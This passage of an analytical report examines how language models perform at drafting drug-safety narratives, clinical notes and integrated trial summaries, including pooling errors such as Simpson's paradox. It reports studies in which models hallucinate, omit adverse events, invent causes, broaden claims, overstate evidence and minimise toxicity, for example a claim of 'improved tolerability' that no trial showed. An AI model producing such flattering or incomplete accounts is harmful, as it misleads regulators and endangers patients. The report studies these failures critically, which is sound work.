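The faulty summary still scored 0.94 out of 1 on BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. The team also tried to detect hallucinations from the probability the model assigned to each piece of text it generated. They found no useful pattern, even in an answer Gemma made up entirely. All the models tended to skip or misrepresent important sequences of events.

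In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff a language model tool called Elsa, and summarizing adverse events is one of its stated uses. A reviewer may therefore read one model's summary of a narrative that another model drafted, and either model could omit a restart date.

*The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger test by researchers at Harvard, MIT and the drug company GSK, which funded it. They trained a small multilingual model, mt5-xl, to turn Japanese safety reports into English narratives. Drug safety experts then reviewed 210 of the narratives, from a sample that prioritized serious cases.

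| Problem in the English narrative | Narratives affected (out of 210) |
|---|---|
| Wrong or missing adverse event, or wrong outcome | 149 (71%) |
| Wrong dates or times | 135 (64%) |
| Wrong drug name or drug information | 127 (60%) |
| Problem with the time from dose to event | 48 (23%) |
| Error about stopping or restarting the drug | 13 (6%) |

The experts judged only 73 narratives (35%) clinically accurate. Missing information about causality was among the most frequent errors outside the listed categories. The 6% error rate for stopping and restarting may be low partly because its denominator is all 210 narratives, and many such reports contain no information about a restart. A contractor had produced human translations of the same 210 reports, and reviewers judged only 125 of those translations (60%) correct.

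These rates come from an outdated model. The guardrails, which are automatic checks around the model, are of more lasting interest. One compares the drug names in the source with those in the output and flags any name that appears in only one of them. In a random sample of 20 cases, it caught every drug name that the model had invented. In the invented narrative above, it would catch only the complete loss of sertraline, because the other changes leave the names of both drugs in the output. Hakim and colleagues say their guardrails do not yet address misread dechallenges and rechallenges, which they list among the errors that a safety system should never allow.

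A second guardrail guides human reviewers by highlighting words the model was uncertain about. But the more accurate narratives tended to have higher uncertainty scores. The researchers suggest that the model may have been more confident when it was more likely to be wrong. If so, a reviewer who skipped narratives with low uncertainty scores would miss some of the worst ones.

### Gemini and 30 published cases

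The closest published test of drafting narratives for clinical study reports is a November 2025 conference abstract by Cossio and Pazos, *Leveraging Generative AI for Efficient Patient Safety Narrative Drafting*. They had Google's Gemini draft narratives from 30 published case reports of adverse events attributed to semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic and Wegovy. The case reports averaged 1,025 words, and the software took about ten seconds for each. The template followed ICH E3 and had four parts: demographics and study information, medical history, the adverse event, and test results. Each part received three scores from 1 to 10.

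The average score was 7.5. Cytel's *Enhancing Pharmacovigilance* (2026), a company blog post about the same study, adds several of the higher scores:

| Criterion | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Identifying the adverse event | 9.8 |
| Relevance of key findings | 9.8 |
| Disease and treatment context | 9.4 |
| Extracting earlier medicines | 9.0 |
| Completeness of core demographics | 7.0 |
| Clarity of drug dates and treatment group | 6.4 |

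So Gemini was good at naming the event but much weaker at reporting when the patient took the drug. In the invented case, that would mean getting the low sodium right and the restart date wrong. Cytel attributes the low scores mainly to missing timing details and incomplete demographic data, and says the model was sensitive to inconsistencies in the source reports. Published case reports often lack exact dates and have no trial groups, so the source material may explain some of the low scores. Neither account separates the dates Gemini left out from those missing in the source reports.

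The scores are also hard to reconcile. If 7.5 is the simple average of all 12 scores, the six that Cytel did not publish must average about 6.4, which is as low as the score described in the abstract as the weakest. Perhaps the researchers calculated the average differently.

Neither account gives a score for causality, and a score would have been hard to interpret because of the choice of cases. Doctors usually publish a case like this because they already suspect the drug, so they argue for the link in the source text and the model only has to repeat it. Trial records may instead contain a letter in which the hospital blames an infection and a form on which the investigator blames the drug. The case reports were also finished prose, while a medical writer has to put a trial narrative together from forms, laboratory listings and the safety database.

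Cossio and Pazos both work at Cytel, which sells services to drug companies, and the blog post ends by offering a free strategy session. The post contrasts the ten seconds with the "several hours" a person typically needs, but the study had no human-written narratives for comparison. Even so, the researchers conclude that human oversight remains essential.

### Newer models and the question of cause

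No later test of narrative drafting appears to have been published. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a 2026 systematic review, places only six studies in its category for documentation support, guardrails and similar infrastructure. The newest work on individual cases uses models to judge the cause rather than to write the narrative. For example, *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) divides that judgment among several AI agents.

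A drafting model should report the opinions on record and add none of its own. But if it fills an empty causality field, or finishes a paragraph with a likely explanation, it is judging causality itself. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, tested how well models make such judgments. They took 55 cases from FDA's database, containing 337 pairs of a drug and an adverse event, and had experts rate each pair on a standard causality scale whose main steps are certain, probable, possible and unlikely. A rating of "certain" required a positive rechallenge, so a narrative that omitted the restart would rule out that rating for the woman's case.

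The best setup used Gemini 2.5 Flash and agreed with the experts on 80.4% of the pairs. GPT-5.4 reached 68.6% with its best prompt. A model that answered "unlikely" every time would get 60.8%, which makes both results look less impressive.

Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the experts least often when they had chosen "possible", the middle of the scale. It gave the same answer in only 27.7% of those assessments, and chose "unlikely" in 40.5% and "probable" in 31.8%. Its disagreements therefore leaned slightly toward clearing the drug, but this result rests on just 39 pairs, each assessed five times. Ha and colleagues note that human experts also disagree a good deal about this category.

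One way the test was easier than real casework is that it included only cases with full start and end dates for every drug, presented in a standard format. The models therefore did not have to handle missing dates, which caused problems for Gemini in the Cytel study.

### Evidence from clinical notes

Researchers have checked many more AI-written notes of medical visits than safety narratives. The largest manual evaluation of this kind at its time was the one by Asgari and colleagues, who used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 on mock consultations with family doctors. Its hallucination and omission rates have different denominators:

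| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with the error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Errors judged major | 84 (44% of 191) | 286 (16.7% of 1,712) |

An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The researchers stress that a hallucination was more likely to be major than an omission was, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. The omission rate also understates the problem, because it is a share of all the sentences in the transcripts, including greetings and small talk that no note needs.

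In 20 of the hallucinations, the model suggested a cause for a condition without support in the conversation. This is the same error as the added sentence about sertraline. Another 56 hallucinations reversed a clinically relevant fact.

The rates are averages over 18 experiments, most with different prompts or workflows, and they varied widely between experiments. Telling the model to record all important negative findings, along with other changes to style and layout, cut major omissions in 25 notes from 24 to 10. Compared with the same earlier prompt, having the model break the conversation into separate facts before writing raised major omissions from 24 to 47 and major hallucinations from 4 to 25. A narrative tool that first extracts facts could have similar problems, perhaps because a list of facts loses the order of events. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, and the first prompts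 they tested came from its product.

The study of emergency department summaries compared two generations of model on real patient cases. Reviewers checked 100 summaries by each model against the doctor's original note.

| Summaries with at least one | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | Most common form with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 36% | 10% | Wrong follow-up details (3 errors) |
| Hallucination | 64% | 42% | Filling in redacted text (15) |
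| Omission | 50% | 47% | Leaving out abnormal examination findings (13) |

The newer model contradicted the note much less often, but it left out relevant information almost as often as the older one. Only 33% of its summaries were free of all three kinds of error.

The most dangerous error occurred when GPT-4 filled in text that the hospital had redacted to remove identifying details. It supplied a diagnosis of vertigo "likely due to a stroke", when the patient had a migraine. Safety records also have gaps, such as an unknown stop date or a hospital letter that never arrived, and a plausible guess in one of them would be hard to spot. In two other summaries, GPT-4 invented an explanation for the patient's symptoms or diagnosis.

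One of the omissions was a concern about a Tylenol (acetaminophen) overdose. In a narrative about liver injury, omitting that detail would leave out the main alternative explanation and make the study drug look responsible for the injury.

Omissions have persisted since GPT-4, which is now several generations old. In the 2026 test by Lin and colleagues, two clinicians both confirmed at least one meaningful omission in 24 of 25 AI-written hospital summaries. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes (2025)*, an analysis of feedback from users of note-taking software, found repeated complaints about missing diagnoses, missing examination findings and fabricated information. An error rate can't be estimated from these complaints, because satisfied users may not write in. A 2026 systematic review by Huang, Zhu and Ni, *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical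 Report Generation*, describes the reporting of safety results in this field as sparse and inconsistent.

These rates don't transfer directly to safety narratives. A note usually covers one visit, while a narrative may cover months of records from several places, and the person who edits it has never met the patient. A doctor planning treatment may not care whether a drug was restarted on March 26 or April 3, but that date can determine what a reviewer concludes about the cause of an adverse event.

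Narratives should be easier in one respect, because a trial database normally holds the dose dates, the event dates and the investigator's opinion in separate fields. Ordinary software could copy these into the narrative unchanged, and the model would write only the clinical course. None of these studies tested this approach.

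## Summarizing many studies in one document

Study reports and safety narratives each describe patients in one trial. An integrated summary combines the results of all the trials, so somebody has to decide which trials belong together, whether they measured the same thing and which result to present first. A drafting model usually receives a pooled table that already reflects those decisions. If any of them was poor, the model can copy the table perfectly and still mislead the reader.

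US applications for new drugs contain long integrated summaries in Module 5 and shorter clinical summaries in Module 2. According to FDA's *Integrated Summary of Effectiveness* (2015), the Module 2 summary of efficacy should contain only material discussed in the longer summary. If a draft of the longer summary omits a failed trial, a writer who follows this rule cannot include that trial in the shorter one.

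### Choosing which studies to combine

There is rarely one correct pool of studies. Nilsson (2024), in *Common Mistakes When Pooling Clinical Trial Safety Data*, describes an example program of six studies. Nilsson works at Eli Lilly and was speaking in an FDA webinar for an industry working group, not for the agency. Study 1 enrolled healthy volunteers. Studies 2, 3 and 4 compared the drug with placebo, study 5 was a one-year extension for patients from studies 2 and 4, and study 6 compared two doses. Nilsson combines them in four ways:

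| Purpose | Studies | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the drug | 2, 3, 4 | All doses against placebo |
| Effect of each main dose | 2, 3, 4 | Middle dose, high dose and placebo |
| Effect of a higher dose | 2, 3, 4, 6 | Middle dose against high dose |
| Finding rare events | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | None |

The same document could therefore give several different headache rates for the drug, all of them correct. The last pool helps reviewers find rare events, but it includes an extra year of treatment for some patients on the drug and for none on placebo. A model that took the drug's rate from the last row and the placebo rate from the first would copy both numbers accurately but make an invalid comparison.

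Differences in treatment time can reverse a comparison. Suppose 10 of 100 patients on a drug have a fracture during two years of treatment, and 6 of 100 on placebo have one during a single year. The percentages are 10% and 6%, but the rates are roughly 5 and 6 fractures per 100 patient-years. In its guidance on assessing risks before approval, FDA tells sponsors to account for exposure time when it varies between patients. It also says to generally leave out early studies in healthy volunteers, because adding people with little chance of a reaction can make the risk look smaller.

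Experts disagree about how similar the trials in a pool should be. In its guidance on the Common Technical Document, FDA prefers trials with similar doses, durations and patients. Nilsson accepts more variety, within reason, as long as the statistical method compares patients only with others in the same trial. A checker can't settle this from the draft, but can compare the draft's pools with an analysis plan written in advance, if the company has one. Having no such plan, or writing it too late, is first on Nilsson's list of common mistakes.

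### Making definitions match

Trials in one program may run for years, with different investigators and coders, so similar events may be recorded under different terms. FDA warns that a sponsor can hide a pattern of fluid retention by counting swollen feet, swollen limbs and general swelling as separate events. Grouping events too broadly can also hide a few dangerous cases among many mild ones, as when coders put toxic megacolon, a life-threatening swelling of the colon, under constipation. FDA's examples of bad coding also include recording suicidal thoughts as "emotional lability", the term that made suicidal events hard to recognize in the report on Study 329.

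Different laboratory limits cause similar trouble. Suppose one trial reports that 6% of patients had liver enzymes above three times the normal limit, while another reports that 2% had them above five times the limit. A model might write that liver problems were less common in the second trial. Both percentages would match their tables, so a reader would have to check the two definitions against each other to see that the rates can't be compared.

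The FDA advises sponsors to use a single version of the coding dictionary where possible, to agree on groupings in advance and to explain them in the application. A drafting tool needs those explanations in its input. Without them, the input doesn't show whether the count for "edema" in one study should be added to the count for "peripheral edema" in another.

### A pooled result that points the wrong way

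Even perfectly matched definitions do not make it safe to add up the patients. These two trials are invented:

| Serious adverse events | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | 20/400 (5.0%) | 4/100 (4.0%) |
| Trial 2 | 20/100 (20.0%) | 64/400 (16.0%) |
| Simple total | 40/500 (8.0%) | 68/500 (13.6%) |

Serious events were more common on the drug in both trials, but the combined totals make the drug look much safer than placebo. Trial 2 enrolled sicker patients, and it included four-fifths of the placebo patients but one-fifth of the drug patients. The totals therefore mostly compare healthier people on the drug with sicker people on placebo.

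Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's paradox visualized* explains that randomizing patients within each trial does not prevent it, because the bias comes from ignoring differences between the trials. Treating all 1,000 patients as one trial gives a p-value of about 0.004, so a significance test on the totals would make the false benefit look well established.

A model could summarize the bottom row of the table as, "Serious adverse events were less frequent on the drug than on placebo (8.0% versus 13.6%)." The numbers and the direction match the source, so the sentence would pass both a fact-by-fact check and a review by a quality-control reader who had only the pooled table.

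A stratified analysis avoids the problem by comparing the groups within each trial before combining anything. One standard version, the Mantel-Haenszel method, works like this for the difference in risk:

1. Subtract the placebo rate from the drug rate in each trial. The differences are 1 percentage point in trial 1 and 4 in trial 2.
2. Give each trial a weight equal to (drug patients × placebo patients) ÷ all patients. For trial 1 this is 400 × 100 ÷ 500 = 80, and for trial 2 it is 100 × 400 ÷ 500 = 80.
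3. Take the weighted average, (80 × 1 + 80 × 4) ÷ 160 = 2.5 percentage points.

The drug now has the higher rate, as it did in each trial. Nilsson also recommends study-size adjusted percentages, which weight each trial's rates by its share of all patients. The trials here are the same size, so the adjusted rates are simple averages, 12.5% on the drug and 10% on placebo.

Chance could explain the difference in serious event rates, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.3 to 7.3 percentage points. A fair draft would give the rates in both trials, the stratified difference and its interval, and would claim neither a benefit nor a proven harm.

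The invented trials are extreme, since few sponsors would give placebo to four patients for every one on the drug. But the reversal can happen with more ordinary numbers. In one of Nilsson's examples, with three trials and about 26,000 patients, the odds ratio was above 1 in every trial (1.2, 1.7 and 1.3), so events were more common on the drug. Simple addition gave an odds ratio of 0.97, while the stratified analysis gave 1.31.

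Simple addition can also create a false alarm. In another of Nilsson's examples, one trial compares a new drug with placebo and has an event rate of 1% in both groups, while a second compares it with an older drug and has a rate of 5% in both. Adding together the patients from the two trials gives a rate of 3.9% on the new drug and 1% on placebo, although neither trial found any difference.

Simple addition is nevertheless common in drug applications, according to the same FDA guidance that urges caution about pooling. *Pooling, meta-analysis, and the evaluation of drug safety* describes it as the usual way to prepare an integrated safety report. A model may therefore receive such totals from the company's statisticians, or calculate them itself if someone gives it two study reports and asks for an overall rate.

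If the model is given only the pooled totals, a better prompt can't fix the draft, so the statisticians have to supply the rates for each trial and the stratified result. Ordinary software could then flag any pooled comparison that goes in the opposite direction from most of the individual trials. This would help companies follow the FDA's advice to carefully examine any pooled analysis that weakens a safety signal from a single study.

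### Deciding what to put first

In its guidance on the Common Technical Document, FDA asks sponsors to list adverse events within each body system from most to least frequent. That order makes events easy to find in a table, but it is a poor guide to what the text should emphasize. FDA explains that a death from a heart attack in a trial of patients with heart disease may reveal little by itself, while even one death from liver injury may be informative. To judge which death deserves more emphasis, a writer has to know which patients the trial enrolled and what such patients usually die of.

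A rare event may also make sense only when considered with related events. The agency's example is a single sudden death, which is easier to interpret if other patients, possibly in other trials, fainted or had palpitations or abnormal heart rhythms. If a drafting tool summarizes each trial separately and then merges the summaries, it may drop the fainting before anyone can connect it with the death.

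Summarizing efficacy involves similar choices. FDA says the integrated summary should cover the failed trials and explain why some trials are more persuasive than others. For subgroups such as women or older patients, the agency asks for one analysis of all the controlled trials and another that excludes trials in which the drug had no overall effect. The second analysis will tend to look better, so a draft that reported only that one could mislead readers even if every figure were accurate.

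Models may tend to keep material in the order they receive it. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared summaries by people with those by five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On all five datasets, which ranged from news and novels to European laws, the models followed the order of the source more closely than people did. In an integrated summary, this could give prominence to whichever study the software placed first in the prompt.

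### The Takeda and Weave test

Eser and colleagues ran the most detailed test of a model on a regulatory summary of many studies, using Weave's software on Takeda's laboratory and animal studies. Such summaries describe studies one after another more than they pool the results, so the test shows more about how the model selects and emphasizes findings than about how it handles statistics.

The researchers used 119 source reports from two applications for biological drugs that the FDA had cleared. A regulatory writer and an engineer first adjusted the prompts on five reports from each application and left those reports out of the scoring. The software then extracted the text from the PDFs, sorted it by section and inserted it into prompts that followed Takeda's style guide, which it sent to GPT-4 Turbo. A single assessor scored the drafts from 0 to 3 on many detailed criteria, and the researchers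 converted the scores to percentages of the maximum.

| | Application 1 | Application 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source reports | 61 | 58 |
| Time to produce the drafts | 3.7 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Overall quality | 69.6% | 77.9% |
| Completeness, drug levels in the body | 61% | 76% |
| Completeness, toxicology | 32% | 59% |
| Emphasis, toxicology | 6.7% | 37% |

The drafts scored well for correctness, but they were three to five times as long as documents by expert writers and still left out basic information. The software repeated buffer recipes and lists of measurements but left out findings. Essential details of study design were missing from 35% of the summaries. Some drafts omitted the control groups' results, so a reader could not verify a claim that an effect grew with the dose.

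The paper defines a "critical regulatory error" as one likely to alter how a regulator interprets safety, efficacy or compliance. The missing dose-formulation analyses already cast doubt on the paper's claim that the drafts contained no such errors. The definition's other example is a mistake about the "no observed adverse effect level", the highest dose at which a study finds no harm. The drafts contain this kind of mistake too, since they give such levels for experiments on cells or tissue, where the concept does not apply.

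Perhaps the assessor thought these errors would not have changed FDA's view. The expert panel that reviewed the drafts said no single error "would necessarily compromise regulatory acceptance", but that test is more lenient than the definition's. An error can change how a regulator reads a toxicology study without preventing acceptance of the application. Because there was only one assessor, we also can't know whether a second would have agreed.

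Eser and colleagues respond to criticisms of the drafts by saying that further instructions to the model can correct all the problems, and that expert editing is an expected part of the process. They did not test this. Some repairs would be easy, since an editor can delete a repeated paragraph without opening another document. But restoring a missing control group means going back to the source reports, which total more than 30,000 pages across the two applications.

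The reported 97% time saving covers only the first draft and compares the software's measured time with an estimate of about 100 hours for a human writer. The paper infers from a quality score that 10% to 25% of the generated content needed revision, but that score doesn't measure how much of the text needed revision. Elsewhere, the paper reports that 70% to 80% of cases needed shortening.

Takeda and Weave paid for the study. Weave's researchers hold shares in Weave, and most of Takeda's hold shares in Takeda. The researcher credited with the expert analysis was a consultant with no shares in either company. These interests are a reason to doubt the favorable conclusions, but much of the evidence against the drafts comes from the same paper.

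### Newer models and longer sources

Since GPT-4 Turbo, models have probably improved most at combining sources that agree, and there is less evidence that they have improved with sources that conflict. This is inferred from other tasks, because nobody appears to have published a test on a clinical integrated summary of safety or repeated the Takeda test with a newer model.

Length still causes omissions. In the hospital records that Lin and colleagues studied, an admission averaged about 580 sentences, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries had an average of 5.6 confirmed omissions each. The true number may be higher, because the clinicians checked only the ten most likely candidates that the detection system had found. *MMLDSum-LLM* (2026) reports that its model, trained to summarize long documents with images, may still miss crucial details when the evidence is sparse and scattered across distant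 sections. Rare harms in an integrated summary are usually scattered in this way.

Human writers also still have an advantage over models on general texts. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, readers ranked the human summary above the model's 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. They rated human summaries more informative and more faithful, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale, but found those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 more coherent. None of the texts were clinical, and the test did not compare older models with newer ones.

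*Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on conflicting studies. It tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on 3,602 questions, each with a few research abstracts. The abstracts either agreed, seemed to disagree because the study conditions differed, or disagreed in a way that nothing in them could explain. The strongest models usually passed more than 85% of the questions with compatible studies.

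The models were much worse at identifying real disagreement. Overall, they labeled 34.9% of the unexplained conflicts as conflicts that study conditions could explain. A model making the same mistake in an integrated summary might write, "The difference between the trials reflects the older population in trial 2," when no analysis had shown that age mattered. Input length can't be the cause, because the abstracts for each question averaged only 929 words.

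Zhang and colleagues also asked the models for a main conclusion. On the unexplained conflicts, the models' answers matched the one chosen by human reviewers only 4% to 34% of the time, even when the prompt included the type of conflict and the rule for handling it. In most of the failures, the model declined to choose a side, which the benchmark counted as wrong. These failures matter less for drug applications than the low match rates suggest, because FDA asks sponsors whose trials differ greatly on a harm to present the range of results instead of a single pooled value, so regulators often want both sides set out. One of the eight models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, also helped build the dataset and served as the main judge, although human reviewers confirmed the labels.

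An error in one study report can also spread to the integrated summary. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) tested models on the conclusions of 81 published meta-analyses. When the material included incorrect evidence, every model failed to reject it and worked it into a coherent but false conclusion. Checking the integrated summary against the study reports would not catch an error that was already in one of the reports.

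Counting the same evidence twice may be easier to fix. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.5 a report of a trial and two further reports, one from the same trial and one from an independent trial. When asked directly, the model identified the independent trial in all ten attempts on each of three medical topics. But when it weighed the evidence in a separate task, it treated the second report of the same trial as independent support in all five attempts on each topic.

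On two later topics, the researchers added study identifiers and told the model to combine the evidence by trial. The error rate fell from four in five attempts to zero, and the model still credited the independent trial. Five topics are a small sample, and repeated attempts on the same text add little evidence.

Drug programs contain many overlaps of this kind. In Nilsson's example, everyone in the extension study had already taken part in study 2 or study 4. A model that added up the participants in each study would count those people twice and overstate how many had ever taken the drug, which would make a rare harm look rarer. The model wouldn't need to work out who had been in which trial if it were given one identifier per patient, or if the statisticians supplied the total.

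## Whether drafts lean toward the favorable reading

A model can make many errors without biasing a summary for or against the drug. If it miscopies numbers at random, roughly half the mistakes should make the drug look better and half should make it look worse, so they tend to cancel out across the studies in an application. But if most of the mistakes make the drug look better, they add up across those studies.

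Some of the errors described so far make a drug look safer than the source does, and others make it look more harmful. The small model Gemma exaggerated one suspected drug reaction, and the drafts for Takeda left out findings of harm and added others that were not in the source. Examples like these can't show whether drafts lean toward the favorable reading, because that requires counting the errors in each direction.

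### A test for the direction of errors

Suppose graders find 20 errors that change how the drug looks, and 15 of them favor it. If the model has no lean, each error is like a coin toss, and the probability of 15 or more in the drug's favor is

[C(20,15) + C(20,16) + … + C(20,20)] ÷ 2²⁰ = 21,700 ÷ 1,048,576 ≈ 0.021

where C(20,15) is the number of ways to choose 15 errors out of 20. A lean against the drug would matter too, so the two-sided test doubles this to about 0.04, just under the usual limit of 0.05. With 14 of 20 the result would be about 0.12. Twenty errors are too few to detect a moderate lean reliably. If 65% of a model's errors truly favored the drug, this test would detect the lean only about a quarter of the time.

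Comparing the errors to coin tosses is valid only if the errors are independent. One misread column heading can produce ten errors in the same direction, and graders should count those as one error.

Error counts also reveal a lean only if errors in each direction had an equal chance to occur, which is rarely true of omissions. All five required findings in the invented trial count against the drug, so every omission favors the drug, even if the model drops findings at random. Comparing the omission rates for favorable and unfavorable findings solves this problem. If a list has 40 unfavorable findings and 10 favorable ones, and a model omits 10% of each, four of its five omissions will favor the drug even though the model has no lean.

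Graders could also give the model the same table twice, swapping the "drug" and "placebo" labels the second time. An unbiased model would describe the difference between 48 and 28 serious adverse events equally firmly, whichever group had more.

Human review can make a summary lean toward the favorable reading even when the model's draft did not. Suppose a draft has ten errors that make the drug look worse and ten that make it look better. If the company's reviewers catch nine of the first kind but only six of the second, the final document has one error against the drug and four in its favor.

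No published test of study reports, safety narratives or integrated summaries appears to have counted errors by direction, favorable or unfavorable. The closest is the causality test by Ha and colleagues, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash's disagreements with experts leaned slightly toward clearing the drug. Most of the other evidence on direction comes from journal abstracts and nonmedical texts.

### When the source already contains spin

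*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether spin influences models as it influences doctors. It used the 30 pairs of cancer abstracts from the trial with 300 clinicians. Both abstracts in a pair describe the same trial, which missed its primary outcome, but only one contains spin. The 22 models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several models specialized in medicine. Each model rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients on a scale from 0 to 10.

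Spin raised the models' ratings by an average of 3.38 points and the clinicians' by 0.71, and it affected every model's ratings more than the clinicians'. Yet when Yun and colleagues asked directly whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. So spin may still affect a model's output on other tasks even if the model can detect it.

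Part of the shift may be reasonable, because the two versions differ in content as well as tone. In one pair, the original abstract highlights a significant result in a subgroup, while the rewritten one gives the nonsignificant overall result. But the difference in content can't explain why the models shifted much more than the clinicians, who read the same abstracts.

The spin also carried over into summaries. All 22 models rewrote the abstracts in plain language, and two models then rated the treatments from the rewritten texts alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated treatments 2.47 points higher when the original abstract contained spin, and GPT-4o Mini rated them 3.59 points higher. No people rated the treatments from the summaries, and both rating models are sensitive to spin. Yun and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the models made the spin any worse.

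They also tried three ways of reducing its effect on the ratings:

| What the prompt included | Average shift caused by spin |
|---|---|
| Only the question about benefit | 3.38 |
| The model's own earlier verdict on whether the abstract had spin | 2.59 |
| The correct answer on whether it had spin | 1.94 |
| An instruction to look for spin first, then rate the benefit | 1.14 |

The last prompt worked best, but the shift was still larger than the clinicians'. A smaller shift doesn't prove better judgment, because a model that discounted the claims in every abstract would also show one. In an example from the paper, the last prompt lowered GPT-4o Mini's rating of the abstract with spin from 7 to 4, and its rating of the neutral version from 3 to 2. The researchers did not test whether these prompts produce better summaries.

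All the models are now several generations old. If newer ones behave similarly, the risk is lower for the results sections of a CSR, where the model works mainly from tables, than for a synopsis or an integrated summary, which draw on text the sponsor has already written.

### Broader claims and softened harms

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three kinds of broad claim: statements about a whole category of people or things, results stated in the present tense, and recommendations. For example, "the drug reduces pain" is a broad version of "the drug reduced pain in the patients studied."

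The table covers 100 medical abstracts, each summarized in response to a simple request. Of these abstracts, 80 had only restricted conclusions and 20 already had a broad one.

| Model | Restricted conclusions made broad (of 80) | Broad conclusions made restricted (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 (89%) | 2 (10%) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 (60%) | 3 (15%) |
| DeepSeek | 29 (36%) | 3 (15%) |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 (33%) | 5 (25%) |
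| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 (28%) | 2 (10%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 (18%) | 3 (15%) |

The comparison should use rates because four times as many abstracts could become broader as could become narrower. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened and narrowed conclusions at nearly equal rates, although its raw counts (14 broadened, 3 narrowed) would look like a clear lean on the coin-toss test (p = 0.01). The imbalance in the abstracts can't explain the lean in Llama 3.3 and ChatGPT-4o. In the researchers' own analysis, the summaries by GPT-3.5 and the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals, although the difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close to significant (p = 0.064).

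At a temperature of 0, which minimizes randomness in a model's choice of words, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). With that instruction, DeepSeek broadened 67 conclusions instead of 29, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 8 instead of 14. Nobody knows why the instruction backfired, but it did not mention tense or scope, so a model could follow it and still broaden a claim.

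For 100 medical articles, the researchers also had expert summaries from the newsletter NEJM Journal Watch. The odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The relative difference in how often broad claims appeared is smaller than this odds ratio. If 40% of the experts' summaries had a broad claim, for instance, the ratio would imply that 76% of the models' did, or about twice as many.

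A summary can broaden a claim without playing down a harm. "The drug raises liver enzymes" is broader than "liver enzymes rose in 20 of 400 patients", and it makes the drug look worse. Sometimes a broader claim makes the drug look better. The abstract of a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, reported that either of two once-weekly doses improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people, with no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" in a sentence that left out the doses, the duration and the lack of effect on body mass index. Peters and Chin-Yee counted broad claims of every kind, so their totals don't show how often models played down a harm.

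Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in newer models. In *Generics in science communication*, they asked people and models how best to report a significant result with a medium effect. ChatGPT-5 chose "XYZ is an effective treatment" 52% of the time, compared with 6% of the people surveyed. Most people preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", as did DeepSeek-V3.1.

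*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studied systems that search for sources and write long reports on them. A language model acting as judge compared each report's main conclusions with the evidence for and against them in the cited documents. On one set of questions, it rated 29% of GPT 5.6 Luna's conclusions, 52% of Claude Opus 5.5's and 93% of Gemini Deep Research's as materially stronger than the evidence allowed. The true rates may be lower, since a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's decisions to flag a conclusion.

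Luna had opened only 19% of the documents it cited. When the researchers supplied the full documents and told the model to match its claims to the evidence, its rate fell from 29% to 12%, and Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 61% to 25%. Either change alone lowered the rates much less. So instructions about accuracy can help, at least when they are specific and the model is given the evidence. For an integrated summary, that means supplying the study reports as well as their synopses.

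This study doesn't measure bias toward treatments either, because it would count an overconfident claim that a drug is dangerous the same way as an overconfident claim that it works.

### A false claim of better tolerability

In *Summarizing clinical evidence utilizing large language models for cancer treatments* (Rubinstein, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025), four models each wrote one synopsis on each of six treatments, and two blood cancer specialists reviewed the 24 synopses. Llama wrote that the combination KRd had "similar efficacy but improved tolerability" compared with the combination VRd in the ENDURANCE trial. The trial had not shown KRd to be more effective or better tolerated.

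The specialists' finding that Claude 3.5's synopses often minimized or omitted evidence of toxicity is more worrying for drug submissions. A check for false statements would not catch such omissions. The specialists found no hallucinations in these synopses and scored Claude 3.5 highest on every measure, although its accuracy averaged only 3.92 out of 5.

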